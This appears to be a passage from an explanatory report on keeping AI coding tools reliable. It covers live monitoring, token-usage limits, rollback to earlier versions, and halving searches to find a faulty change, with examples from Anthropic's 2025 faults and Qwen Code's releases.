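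*Live monitoring* measures the service while people use it. It can quickly detect crashes, slow responses and failed payments, and counting tokens would have exposed the 52% jump in Qwen Code. Plausible but wrong output is much harder to detect. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which could catch faults that appear only there. It still wants reports from users because they can notice problems that automatic checks miss.

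Monitoring requires limits chosen in advance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that Qwen Code's tokens per task more than doubled between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, while the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%. A strict limit on tokens per task would have blocked that release, although some users might have preferred the new version.

*Rollback*, or returning to an earlier version, lets developers remove a fault without understanding it. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection fault on Claude Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution. But rollback does not undo what the program has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's data. It also requires an earlier version that is still safe and compatible with the rest of the system.

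Rolling back late can be difficult even if every old version is available. Qwen Code's developers merged about 20 changes per day. At that rate, a fault that stayed in the code for 15 days, as Claude Code's deletion bug did, would be followed by about 300 other changes. Returning to the version before the fault would discard all of them.

Developers can search for the faulty change by testing a version halfway through the history, then repeating this in the half where the fault first appeared. For 300 changes, this takes about nine tests. They can then try to reverse that change alone, though later code may depend on it. The search also needs a test that reliably shows the fault, which the developers lacked when the update went out.
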